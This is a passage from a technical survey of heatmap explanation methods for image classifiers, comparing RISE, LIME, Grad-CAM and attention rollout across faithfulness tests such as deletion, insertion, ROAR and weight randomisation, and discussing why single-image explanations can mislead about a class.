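When the corrected version of RISE uses the scores, it gives the face an importance of 0.5 and the legs 0.2. When it uses only the labels, it gives the face 1 and the legs 0, because showing or hiding the legs never changes the label.

The loss is smaller in an image with many regions, since a weak region will change the label in some of the random combinations, but finding these combinations takes more queries. Occlusion loses more because it covers one region at a time. If the classifier is confident, covering any one patch may not change the label, and the map then stays blank. The user also cannot explain a class that came second unless some masked copies receive that label. ReX, which searches for small regions that keep the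 original label, loses less because its search relies mainly on the label.

### Grad-CAM has no single form on a vision transformer

Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its average gradient and adds up the results. On a convolutional network, the user only has to choose a layer, normally the last one. A standard vision transformer has no feature maps of this kind. It consists of a series of blocks, each of which processes a list of tokens, and the output layer reads only the class token. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, describe the choices that a user has to make:

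1. **The block.** Later blocks contain more information about the class, but self-attention has also mixed the patches more thoroughly.
2. **The tensor**, meaning the array of numbers that takes the place of the feature maps. Each block offers six candidates: the tokens after the first normalisation step, the attention weights between tokens, the output of the attention step, the tokens after the second normalisation step, the output of the small network that follows, and the output of the whole block.
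3. **The gradients.** The weights can come from the average gradient over all patch tokens or from the gradient at the class token alone.
4. **The heads.** Self-attention runs several times in parallel, in what researchers call heads. For tensors that keep the heads separate, the user can add them up before or after setting negative values to zero.

The user then drops the class token and arranges the remaining values in the order of the image patches.

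Each choice can change the map. For example, suppose one head gives a patch a value of 3 and another gives it −4. If the method adds the values before setting negatives to zero, the sum is −1, which becomes 0, and the patch stays dark. If it sets negatives to zero first, the sum is 3 and the patch is highlighted.

The choice of gradients matters most in the last block. The output layer uses only the class token, which the patch tokens no longer affect after the final attention step. From that point on, the gradient of the class score with respect to the patch tokens is zero, so a map that averages these gradients is blank even if the network classified the image correctly and with confidence.

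ViT-B/16, a standard model, has 12 blocks. Choosing among six tensors and two kinds of gradient in each block already gives 144 combinations, and Wall and colleagues put the number of plausible maps at well over 100. They computed many of them for a photograph of a terrier. Some highlighted the dog, others its surroundings, and some looked almost like the reverse of the expected map. Maps from the middle blocks often looked better than those from the last. Researchers could therefore pick the most attractive map, perhaps without realising it, though the example doesn't show which map is most faithful.

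Wall and colleagues then checked how researchers report these choices. In April 2026 they searched for papers that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to vision transformers. They screened about 550 candidates from major computer vision conferences, NeurIPS and the journal IEEE Access, and kept 175.

| What the paper offers as the basis for its method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 (58%) |
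| A justification, or earlier work on transformers that it follows | 26 (15%) |
| Earlier work on transformers, without saying whether it follows it | 18 (10%) |
| Only a software library | 17 (10%) |
| Nothing | 13 (7%) |

The 26 papers in the second row used 13 different versions of the method. Most of the 175 papers used the heatmaps only as illustrations, but 23 made them part of a larger system and 17 used them for quantitative analysis. In those two groups, an unreported choice can affect the results as well as the heatmaps.

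The audit measures reporting, so a paper in the first row may still have used a sensible version. Wall and colleagues also count Swin networks as vision transformers, and because these end in a spatial grid, Grad-CAM is much less ambiguous for them. The 58% may therefore somewhat overstate the problem. For a standard vision transformer, however, readers can't reproduce the map if they are told only that "we used Grad-CAM". Similarly, a new method that does better than "Grad-CAM" in a comparison has only done better than one version of it.

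### Four networks on semiconductor wafers

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) tested whether an explanation is more faithful when the method suits the network. Their data were 172,950 labelled wafer maps, which they reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Each map shows which chips on a semiconductor wafer work and which are defective. The classifier has to recognise one of eight defect patterns, such as a ring or a scratch, or report that there is none.

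One study trained four networks from scratch, three times each, and paired each with a method that fits its structure. It used Grad-CAM for two convolutional networks (a ResNet-18 with added attention modules and a DenseNet-121) and for Swin-Tiny, even though Swin-Tiny is a transformer. For ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, it used attention rollout, which traces how information from the image patches reaches the class token.

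Attention rollout starts from the attention weights, which state how much each token takes from every other token. In block $l$, it averages these weights over the heads to get a matrix $\bar{A}^{(l)}$. It then mixes this matrix equally with the identity matrix $I$, because each token also carries its own content forward, and multiplies the results for all $L$ blocks:

$$R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2} \bar{A}^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

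The class token's row of $R$ gives one value per patch. The method needs the attention weights but no gradients, and it gives the same map for every class.

The main measure was the deletion score, which is the average probability of the predicted class as pixels are removed from most to least important. Lower scores are better. The second column below shows the score when pixels are removed in random order.

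| Network and matched method | Matched method | Random order | RISE | Matched method, with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.211 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

The figures in the first column are averages over three trained copies of each network, on 594 images in total. The figures in the other columns come from one copy and 198 images.

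Grad-CAM did no better than a random order on the two convolutional networks. Its maps for the ResNet-18 highlighted the upper left of nearly every wafer, whatever the defect. Attention rollout did much better on ViT-Tiny, even though that was the least accurate of the four classifiers. The difference in accuracy doesn't explain the result, because the networks ranked the same on the 140 images that all four classified correctly.

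RISE scored about 0.1 on every network. All four networks therefore relied on pixels that a suitable method could find but Grad-CAM had missed. Jia, Zhao and Li conclude that the differences in the first column came from the explanation methods, not from what the networks had learned. But RISE also had an advantage in this test because it hides pixels by setting them to zero, which is also how the deletion test removed them.

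When Jia, Zhao and Li blurred the removed pixels instead of setting them to zero, the two transformers went from the best scores to the worst. ViT-Tiny still scored better than Swin-Tiny, and the ResNet-18 better than the DenseNet-121. Zero is the background value in a wafer map, so setting a defective chip to zero removes it completely. Blurring mixes the chip with its neighbours and may leave a compact defect partly visible, which lowers the score of a map that located the defect precisely. But setting chips to zero creates holes that no real wafer has. The blur test covered only the matched methods, so it doesn't show whether RISE would have kept its lead.

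### What the Swin network adds

A method might suit a network because of the type of computation, convolution or self-attention, or because of how the network passes its final features to the output layer. The study could not have separated these two reasons with only convolutional networks and ViT-Tiny, which differ in both. Swin-Tiny uses self-attention but averages over a final spatial grid, as a convolutional network does. It also limits self-attention to small windows and merges neighbouring patches from stage to stage.

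Grad-CAM can therefore use Swin's last stage directly. Attention rollout does not work on Swin, because the network has no class token and its windows do not give a single path from every patch to the output. The rule "Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, rollout for transformers" fails here, so the user has to check the network's final layers. The scores add little to this argument, because Swin's grid had only 2 by 2 cells, each covering a quarter of the wafer. That is too coarse to single out a defect, and the deletion score was only slightly better than random.

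Jia, Zhao and Li also applied Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny. Grad-CAM's deletion score was 0.492, about the same as for a random order, while attention rollout scored 0.221 on the same trained copy. Using the class token's attention in the last block alone gave 0.367, so following the attention through all the blocks improved the map considerably.

Grad-CAM probably did poorly because of where Jia, Zhao and Li took the gradients, rather than because it is unsuited to transformers. They used the last block, where the gradients of the patch tokens can vanish, and one of the maps they show is blank. Ntrougkas and colleagues obtained much more useful Grad-CAM maps from a larger vision transformer. The wafer result is therefore evidence against only one version of Grad-CAM on transformers.

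### Model-agnostic methods also depend on the model

RISE's scores were no longer uniform on a second dataset. Jia, Zhao and Li repeated the test on photographs of products such as carpets, metal nuts and transistors, using networks that were pretrained on ImageNet and had to tell defective items from good ones. RISE's deletion scores ranged from 0.656 to 0.938, and Grad-CAM did better than RISE on all three networks with a spatial grid. On the ResNet-18, for example, Grad-CAM scored 0.413 and RISE 0.886. RISE did better than the matched method only on the vision transformer. Finer masks gave no consistent improvement.

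This was an exploratory test with one trained copy of each network. RISE did better on the ResNet-18 and Swin under a second measure, which restores pixels instead of removing them. Jia, Zhao and Li suggest that the ImageNet training gave the networks more varied internal features. Alternatively, a network trained to find defects may mistake a blank patch for a defect. Hiding the real defect would then hardly lower the score for "defective", so RISE would have little to measure.

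LIME and RISE use a network's scores for images partly covered by patches. Two networks can give the same scores for every ordinary photograph but different scores when grey patches are added. Suppose both recognise a cow by its face. The first network's score depends only on whether the face is visible, not on the grey patches themselves, so RISE highlights the face. The second gives "cow" a low score whenever half the image is grey, so its scores are low for almost every mask and its RISE map is nearly flat.

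Karjauv found a clear case of a patch changing a network's answer. When he covered the garden spider in the photograph of the web, some nearby cells of a ResNet-50 changed from "spider web" to "garden spider". To test whether the network was using the web as a sign of a spider, he had an image generator remove the spider and fill in the web. The cells' answer was then correctly "spider web". Covering the same area again changed some of them to "garden spider", and a different patch colour had the same effect, so the patch itself had caused the change. Karjauv's evidence here is a single photograph, and he does not settle how the patch causes the change.

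Even the ranking of methods can change with the network. Ntrougkas and colleagues compared Grad-CAM and RISE on three ImageNet classifiers. They removed pixels in order of importance, filled the gaps using the surrounding pixels, and recorded how often the predicted label stayed the same, averaged over different amounts of removal. If a map is good, the label should usually change when the most important pixels are removed and usually stay the same when the least important ones are.

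| Network | Most important removed: Grad-CAM | Most important removed: RISE | Least important removed: Grad-CAM | Least important removed: RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 21.3% | 22.7% | 65.8% | 69.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 24.8% | 23.4% | 73.4% | 73.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 27.7% | 36.9% | 71.9% | 76.3% |

RISE was better than Grad-CAM at identifying unimportant pixels on all three networks. It was about as good at identifying the most important pixels on the convolutional networks, but clearly worse on the vision transformer. Results for different networks are not directly comparable, because some networks are less affected by missing pixels than others, but comparing the two methods on the same network avoids this problem.

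## Which method gives the most faithful heatmap?

No method gives the most faithful heatmap on every test. On convolutional networks from the 2010s, RISE usually beat LIME and Grad-CAM when researchers hid pixels in order of importance and measured how the class score changed. On newer networks it often does worse, and newer methods beat it. Whether LIME or Grad-CAM does better depends on the dataset and the test.

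### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the deletion and insertion tests in their paper on RISE. Both tests plot the probability of the predicted class as pixels change, and the score is the area under the curve. The deletion test sets pixels to zero, starting with the highest-ranked. A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

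Suppose a photograph of a cow has four regions of equal size. One heatmap ranks them face, legs, grass, sky, and another ranks them in the reverse order.

| Share removed | Probability of "cow", face first | Probability of "cow", sky first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The deletion areas are 0.24 and 0.69, and lower is better, so the first heatmap is better. If the insertion test used black instead of blur, the first heatmap's insertion curve would be the right-hand column read from bottom to top. Insertion is therefore like deletion that starts with the least important pixels. Deletion tests whether the classifier needs the top-ranked regions, and insertion tests whether those regions are enough. If a photograph shows two cows, a heatmap that ranks one cow first can do well on insertion but badly on deletion,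 because the second cow keeps the score high after the first is removed.

Petsiuk and colleagues reported these averages for the ImageNet validation images:

| Method | ResNet-50 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | VGG-16 deletion | VGG-16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 | 0.0980 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 | 0.1014 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 | 0.1087 | 0.6149 |
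| Occlusion | 0.1421 | 0.6618 | 0.1158 | 0.5917 |

RISE came first in all four columns, but the comparison favoured it in two ways. On ResNet-50 it used 8,000 masks, while LIME used its default of 1,000 altered copies. LIME has fewer weights to estimate, so it needs fewer copies, but its results still vary between runs. The deletion test also sets pixels to zero, as RISE does, whereas Grad-CAM never alters the image. The gaps are also small, with LIME and Grad-CAM differing by only 0.0015 on ResNet-50 deletion.

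### The pointing game and agreement with occlusion

The pointing game counts a hit when a heatmap's highest point lies inside a box that people drew around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues ran it on two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and COCO, whose scenes are more crowded. The table includes c-MWP, an older method that traces a class score backwards through the network.

| Network and photographs | CAM | c-MWP | RISE |
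|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, VOC | 90.60% | 89.20% | 88.94% |
| ResNet-50, COCO | 58.40% | 57.40% | 55.58% |
| VGG-16, VOC | – | 80.00% | 87.33% |
| VGG-16, COCO | – | 49.60% | 50.71% |

In a comparison on ResNet-50 that did not include LIME, the original class activation map (CAM) outperformed RISE. RISE had earlier outperformed Grad-CAM on the deletion and insertion tests with the same type of network. For a pooling network like ResNet-50, CAM and Grad-CAM give the same map except that Grad-CAM applies a ReLU, so the change of test probably explains why RISE did better than Grad-CAM but worse than CAM.

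The pointing game measures location, not faithfulness. It also uses only one point from each map, so a map can count as a hit even if most of what it highlights is irrelevant.

The Grad-CAM paper modified the pointing game to test maps for the network's five most likely classes. A map for a class absent from the photograph also counted as a hit if it stayed weak everywhere. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%. However, the network had ranked those absent classes among its top five, so a faithful map might have needed to show what suggested them.

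Grad-CAM's developers compared heatmaps with occlusion maps on 2,510 VOC photographs. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank all locations identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Grad-CAM reached 0.254, c-MWP 0.220 and CAM 0.208. The developers concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the existing methods, but 0.254 is a weak correlation. The ranks in one map account for only about 6% (0.254 squared) of the variation in the ranks of the other.

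Part of this weakness may come from the measure. Covering any one patch of sky hardly changes the score, so the ranking of such patches is mostly noise, and these patches can make up much of a photograph. Occlusion is also an imperfect standard because it misses evidence that appears twice.

### Randomising the network's weights

A heatmap that explains a network should change when the network loses what it has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heatmaps at each stage. Grad-CAM's maps changed, but those from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that draws sharp outlines of objects, stayed nearly the same after the upper layers had become random. Guided backpropagation was therefore showing the structure of the image more than the reasons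 for the label.

Later work repeats this result on other networks. *AgroVisNet* (2026) presents a small network that recognises diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd from leaf photographs. When the developers randomised its output layer and last stage, the Grad-CAM maps became almost uniform.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) measured the rank correlation between maps from trained and randomised versions of four networks. For RISE, it was between −0.034 and −0.003. For Grad-CAM++, it was −0.002 on ConvNeXt (a recent convolutional network), 0.240 on ResNet-50 and −0.485 on VGG-16. The randomised VGG-16 tended to produce a reversed version of the original map, so the two maps were still related.

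Passing this check is weak evidence of faithfulness. A program that drew random noise would pass, because it would produce a new picture every time. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluates LIME, Grad-CAM and occlusion on satellite and aerial images, cites evidence that randomised heatmaps can score highly when the test starts from the top layer. RISE may also pass simply because a randomised classifier probably gives similar scores to all masked copies, which leaves little in the map except sampling noise.

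Checking whether heatmaps change when the network is damaged can expose a method like Eigen-CAM, whose maps stayed the same, but it can't rank the methods that pass. Stability tests, which measure how little a heatmap changes when the image changes slightly, have a similar problem. In one such test in the satellite study, random heatmaps beat every real method on two of three datasets.

### Do the tests measure lost evidence or strange images?

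The main objection to deletion and insertion is that they show the classifier images unlike those it was trained on. If blacking out the cow's face lowers the score, the cause may be the loss of evidence or the black patch itself.

Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledged this problem and chose their fills for practical reasons. Blurring gave every method a higher insertion score because it avoids sharp edges that can suggest a false object. For deletion, blurring small regions did not help because a good classifier could infer the missing detail from the surroundings. The choice of fill can change the ranking of methods.

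Møller and colleagues tested the effect of the fill on ConvNeXt. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. Ra-NEM, their own method, trains a second network to produce maps that score well on these tests.

| What replaces hidden pixels | RISE | Integrated gradients | Ra-NEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros for deletion, blur for insertion | 0.253 | 0.332 | 0.468 |
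| Zeros for both | 0.267 | 0.191 | 0.466 |
| Noise for both | 0.266 | 0.138 | 0.429 |
| Blur for both | 0.198 | 0.160 | 0.261 |

Ra-NEM leads in every row, and Møller and colleagues describe the ranking as apparently stable. But integrated gradients beats RISE in the first row, the standard version of the test, and loses to it in the other three. RISE also did better on a measure of how much of the image must turn black before the label changes, which was 43.8% with RISE's ranking and 53.2% with integrated gradients.

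In ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", researchers compute a heatmap for every training and test image and replace the highest-ranked pixels with a fixed value. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, so that such images are not unfamiliar to it, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. If accuracy falls a lot, the heatmaps had marked pixels that the task requires. Hooker and colleagues, who proposed ROAR in 2019, found that several popular gradient methods did no better than a random ranking.

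They did not test class activation maps, LIME or RISE. The amount of computation is a serious obstacle to testing RISE. With 8,000 masks for each of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, the heatmaps alone would require about 10 billion runs of the classifier.

ROAR also measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the one that produced the heatmaps, and the retrained network can learn to use evidence that the original ignored. If the original recognises cows only by their faces, and the heatmap correctly shows this, removing the pixels it highlights removes the faces. The retrained network may then learn to recognise cows by their legs and lose little accuracy. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class, for example when it matches the outline of a cow.

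ROAD ("remove and debias") keeps the original network and makes the holes harder to detect by replacing each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. When Ntrougkas and colleagues filled gaps in a similar way, RISE no longer outperformed Grad-CAM at finding the most important pixels. The infilled images are still artificial, however, and removing a large object may leave a visible smear.

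Researchers can also test a method on a case where they know what the network can or cannot use. Grad-CAM failed such a test when it highlighted the part of the image that Taimeskhanov and colleagues had hidden from the network. LIME did well in Ribeiro and colleagues' recall test, but that test covered only text.

Another approach, the grid pointing game, joins photographs of different classes into a mosaic. A good map for one class should highlight only that class's photograph. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* applies a strict version that counts only pixels whose importance provably stays the same under small changes to the image. RISE did best, along with LRP, which passes the score backwards through the layers and divides it among the pixels. Grad-CAM did about as well as chance when computed at the input layer, a harsh setting because it normally uses the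 last convolutional layer.

The same paper shows why a mosaic cannot replace the deletion test. Two gradient methods did about as well as chance at finding the right photograph, yet removing the pixels they highlighted sharply lowered the class score.

### Disagreement on the same image

Differences between tests matter more when the methods give different maps. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues compared explanations by the share of top features they have in common, and by whether those features have the same order and sign. The explanations often disagreed, and the data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to resolve the disagreements. The study included LIME and several gradient methods, but not class activation maps or RISE.

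Image explanations differ between methods too. Garreau and Mardaoui showed this by comparing LIME with integrated gradients on Inception. Some of the difference may come from LIME alone, since its weights vary between runs.

Bodria and colleagues got four different explanations of the label "puck" for a photograph of an ice hockey player. LIME highlighted the ice, Grad-CAM the fans, RISE the player, and Grad-CAM++ the player's stick. A user who saw only one of these maps could reach a different conclusion depending on which method produced it.

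Bodria and colleagues also tested which concepts matter to the class "puck", using separate collections of example images. Ice and hockey players mattered, but cheering fans did not. This is evidence against Grad-CAM's map, but the result is about the class as a whole, so it may not hold for this photograph.

The methods agree on some images. When the network labelled a photograph of a mask "shower cap", all of them highlighted a straw hat in the background. But agreement doesn't guarantee a correct map. On a photograph of a seashore, about half the methods, including LIME, RISE and Grad-CAM, highlighted a piece of land as evidence for "seashore". Bodria and colleagues consider this a mistake caused by a second class, "promontory", which the network gave a probability of only 0.04.

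### Benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Møller and colleagues compared nine methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They included RISE and Grad-CAM++, but not LIME or the original Grad-CAM. The scores are again insertion minus deletion.

| Network | RISE | Grad-CAM++ | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.532 (1st of 9) | 0.502 (3rd) | RISE |
| ResNet-50 | 0.568 (2nd of 9) | 0.484 (5th) | Ra-NEM, 0.607 |
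| ConvNeXt | 0.253 (7th of 9) | 0.321 (4th) | Ra-NEM, 0.468 |
| Vision transformer | 0.336 (6th of 8) | 0.254 (8th) | Ra-NEM, 0.506 |

RISE did well on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the two networks in its original evaluation, and poorly on the two newer ones. One of the newer networks, ConvNeXt, is convolutional, so the difference between convolution and self-attention can't explain the drop. Møller and colleagues suggest that RISE's smooth masks suit the older networks better than networks that divide the image into patches, as ConvNeXt and vision transformers do, but they did not test this explanation separately.

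RISE is also slow. On ResNet-50 it took about nine seconds per image, compared with about 0.01 seconds for Grad-CAM++ and 0.003 for Ra-NEM, which first needs about 12 minutes of training.

The largest recent gains come from methods that search for a good ranking. A greedy search divides the image into superpixels and adds them one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves a measure such as the class score. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* compares such searches with RISE on a ResNet-101, using photographs that the network classified correctly:

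| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.622 | 0.248 |
| Greedy search | 0.841 | 0.130 |
| Greedy search with a better starting set (TRACE) | 0.848 | 0.142 |

The searches needed about 4,000 runs of the network per image, no more than RISE normally uses. But they optimise their rankings for almost the same quantity that the insertion test measures, and Ra-NEM trains on it. A high score therefore confirms that the optimisation worked, but it is weaker evidence that the map describes how the network handles the intact photograph, because the search may find combinations of fragments that happen to score highly. The order of the methods also depends on the test, since TRACE improved insertion slightly and made deletion slightly worse.

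Newer versions of class activation maps show the same pattern. In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, Su and Luo (2026) introduced BiCAM, which keeps both positive and negative evidence in a vision transformer, and compared it with AG-CAM, which combines attention weights with gradients. BiCAM kept the score higher when they removed the least important patches first (0.548 against 0.530), but AG-CAM did slightly better when they removed the most important patches first (0.161 against 0.165, where lower is better).

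*DeepFaith* (2025) ranks many methods on ten measures of faithfulness and averages each method's ranks. In three comparisons on ImageNet classifiers, LIME's average ranks were 8.1, 6.6 and 8.5, and Grad-CAM's were 8.2, 6.6 and 7.0. The paper's own new method came first each time. LIME and Grad-CAM nearly tied in the first two comparisons, but their ranks on individual measures differed widely.

### Does any ranking survive a change of test?

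The ranking of LIME and Grad-CAM varies between studies. The table gives their scores from three studies, which used different networks and procedures, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Study and images | LIME deletion | Grad-CAM deletion | LIME insertion | Grad-CAM insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petsiuk and colleagues, ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 0.122 | 0.123 | 0.694 | 0.677 |
| Bodria and colleagues, ImageNet | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
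| Bodria and colleagues, CIFAR | 0.221 | 0.153 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| *DeepFaith*, first comparison | 0.364 | 0.270 | 0.841 | 0.353 |
| *DeepFaith*, second comparison | 0.231 | 0.099 | 0.593 | 0.404 |
| *DeepFaith*, third comparison | 0.169 | 0.088 | 0.562 | 0.367 |

LIME does better on both tests in the first two rows. Grad-CAM does better on both for CIFAR, whose images are very small, probably because LIME's default segmentation can turn such an image into one or two superpixels. In all three of *DeepFaith*'s comparisons, Grad-CAM does better on deletion and LIME on insertion, so a researcher's conclusion would depend on which test they reported.

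RISE's lead over both methods is somewhat more robust. It held in Petsiuk and colleagues' tests on two networks and in Bodria and colleagues' tests on ImageNet and CIFAR, though the second set of tests used only 100 images from each. But these studies removed pixels by setting them to zero and used older or small convolutional networks. The lead over Grad-CAM did not hold when the removed pixels were filled in, or on photographs of industrial products.

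A published ranking is therefore a poor basis for choosing a method for a new classifier. Testing the candidate methods on that classifier is safer, with at least two kinds of fill and a random ranking of pixels for comparison. In their wafer study, Jia, Zhao and Li used a random ranking to show that Grad-CAM's maps were poor.

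## Why might an explanation of one decision fail to describe the class?

A heatmap can correctly explain one decision and still mislead a reader about the class. The network may recognise other images of the class by different features. Even for a single image, different decision rules can produce the same heatmap. A heatmap also marks places in one image, and those places don't correspond to places in other images.

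### Local and global fidelity

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on LIME that "local fidelity does not imply global fidelity". An explanation has local fidelity if it matches the classifier's behaviour near one input, and global fidelity if it matches everywhere. Global fidelity does imply local fidelity, but finding globally faithful explanations that people can understand remained a challenge for complex models.

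Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, express the difference in two formulas. Their explanations are small sets of features. The local relevance of a set $K$ for an input $x$ is the probability that the classifier $f$ gives the same label to a random input $z$ that shares those features with $x$:

$$R_x(K) = P\left[ f(z) = f(x) \mid z_K = x_K \right]$$

The global relevance of $K$ is the average of $R_x(K)$ over all inputs $x$.

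Their example is a model that decides on loans. Suppose it approves only applicants with high income and low debt, and that half of all applicants have high income and, independently, half have low debt. The model refuses everyone with low income, so for these applicants income alone has a local relevance of 1. For applicants with high income, the decision also depends on debt, and another applicant with the same income gets the same decision only half the time. The local relevance of income is then 0.5, and its global relevance is the average of 1 and 0.5, which is 0.75. Income and debt together have a global relevance of 1. The explanation "your income was too low" therefore fully explains many refusals but doesn't explain any approvals.

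Averaging can also make the problem easier. Koriche and Bounia prove that an algorithm can find a nearly optimal global set in a reasonable time if the set is small and the features are independent. The corresponding local problem is much harder in general. Their result doesn't apply directly to photographs, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

### A class can have several routes to the same label

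A network may recognise most horses by their shape and a few by a photographer's watermark. If it relies on the watermark in a fraction $p$ of the images, a random sample of $n$ heatmaps will include none of those images with probability $(1-p)^n$.

| Share of images decided by the watermark | Chance that 20 heatmaps all miss it | Heatmaps needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
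| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

The first row is realistic for at least one dataset. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) cites earlier work that found watermarks in about 20% of the horse training images in PASCAL VOC. A feature that common is easy to find, but if the share were 2%, someone who looked at 20 heatmaps would probably see nothing unusual. Twenty clean heatmaps rule out, with 95% confidence, only features that decide the classification of more than about 14% of the images.

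The table's figures hold only if a heatmap always reveals the watermark when the network relies on it, and the viewer always notices. Hinns and Martens warn that explanations may not always show such a shortcut. If only half of the relevant heatmaps show the watermark, one that decides 2% of the images is as hard to find as one that decides 1%, and the required sample doubles to 299.

However, the calculation applies only to features that nobody suspects. Someone who already suspects watermarks can pick out the images that have them, or add a watermark to other images and see how the score changes. A few well-chosen images may then be enough.

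*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) proposes a test of whether explanations recur across images. The test splits the images at random into two halves, lists the $k$ most frequent explanations in each half, and divides the number of explanations on both lists by the number of distinct explanations on either. The result ranges from 0, when the lists have nothing in common, to 1, when they are identical. A high value is good evidence that the common explanations are stable, but it provides little information about rare ones. For example, if a watermark determines the classification of 2% of the images, the explanation that identifies it may be missing from both lists.

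### Different rules can give the same heatmap

Looking at more images does not help if the heatmaps are ambiguous. Suppose again that one model needs both A and B, another needs only one of them, and the image also contains an irrelevant feature, C. Each model gives the class a score of 1 if its rule is met and 0 if not.

There are eight ways to show or hide the three features. Both A and B are visible in two of them, and at least one is visible in six, so the average scores are 0.25 and 0.75. With all eight weighted equally, LIME and RISE give these results:

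| Result | Both A and B needed | Either A or B enough |
|---|---|---|
| LIME weights for A, B and C | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| LIME intercept | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| RISE values for A, B and C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 1, 1, 0.75 |
| RISE values rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

LIME's weights are identical, and the RISE maps become identical once software rescales them for display. Both pictures correctly show that A and B matter and C doesn't, but a reader can't tell from the heatmap which model they have. The two models disagree on every image with only one of these features. If A is a cow's face and B is grass, the second model recognises a cow on a beach but also labels an empty meadow "cow", while the first model does neither.

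LIME's surrogate distinguishes the two rules, but only through the intercept, which the heatmap leaves out. For an image with only A, the surrogate predicts −0.25 + 0.5 = 0.25 for the first model and 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 for the second. With a threshold of 0.5, both predictions give the right label.

A very narrow kernel would distinguish the rules, but when either A or B is enough on its own, it gives both almost no weight, so a reader would conclude that neither matters.

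Class activation maps have a similar ambiguity. Suppose features A and B each contribute 4 to the raw score for "cow", and the strongest rival class has a fixed score. If that score is 2, either feature is enough for the label "cow". If it is 6, the label requires both. The map for "cow" is the same in both cases.

Real images can fall between the two rules. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) examined a photograph of a seashore that a VGG network labelled "shopping cart" because of a fence. The fence alone gave "shopping cart" a probability of 52%, and adding its reflection raised this to more than 83%. The reflection alone was not enough. A heatmap that highlighted both areas would not show that the reflection depended on the fence.

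### One image can have several sufficient explanations

Shitole and colleagues also measured how often an image contains more than one sufficient set of regions. They divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into 49 patches and searched for minimal sufficient explanations, which are sets of patches that meet two conditions. The network's confidence must stay at or above 90% of its original value when the rest of the image is hidden, and it must fall below that level if any patch is removed from the set.

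About 80% of the images had such an explanation with ten patches or fewer, roughly a fifth of the picture. For a photograph of a goldfinch, the paper shows three different regions that each gave a confident and correct label, although two standard heatmaps might not have marked them as important. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) also shows three such regions for a photograph of a bee-eater, using a ResNet-50.

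It is less clear how common this is. With their widest search, Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 explanations per image that share no patches, and 4.51 if two explanations may share one patch. But the same paper also gives the following distribution:

| Explanations found per image | No shared patches | At most one shared patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 59% |
| 2 | 15% | 16% |
| 3 | 2% | 8% |
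| 4 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 0% | 2% |

The first column implies an average nearer to 1.2 than 1.87, so the paper's figures are inconsistent. The cautious reading is that about 18% of images have at least two entirely separate explanations. The search did not try every combination, so it may have missed some explanations.

If an image has two regions that are each sufficient for the network to recognise the class, a heatmap that marks only one omits a way the network can recognise it, while a heatmap that marks both may suggest that the network needs both. Shitole and colleagues therefore display several explanations together in a structured attention graph, which also shows how far the confidence falls when individual patches are removed.

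*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) tested the graphs on 60 students, divided into three groups. For each of ten images, students chose which of two partly covered versions the network would classify more confidently. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The graphs raised average accuracy from 57% to 86%. Students with Grad-CAM maps averaged 53%, and those with maps from I-GOS, another heatmap method, averaged 54%. Neither kind of heatmap made a significant difference.

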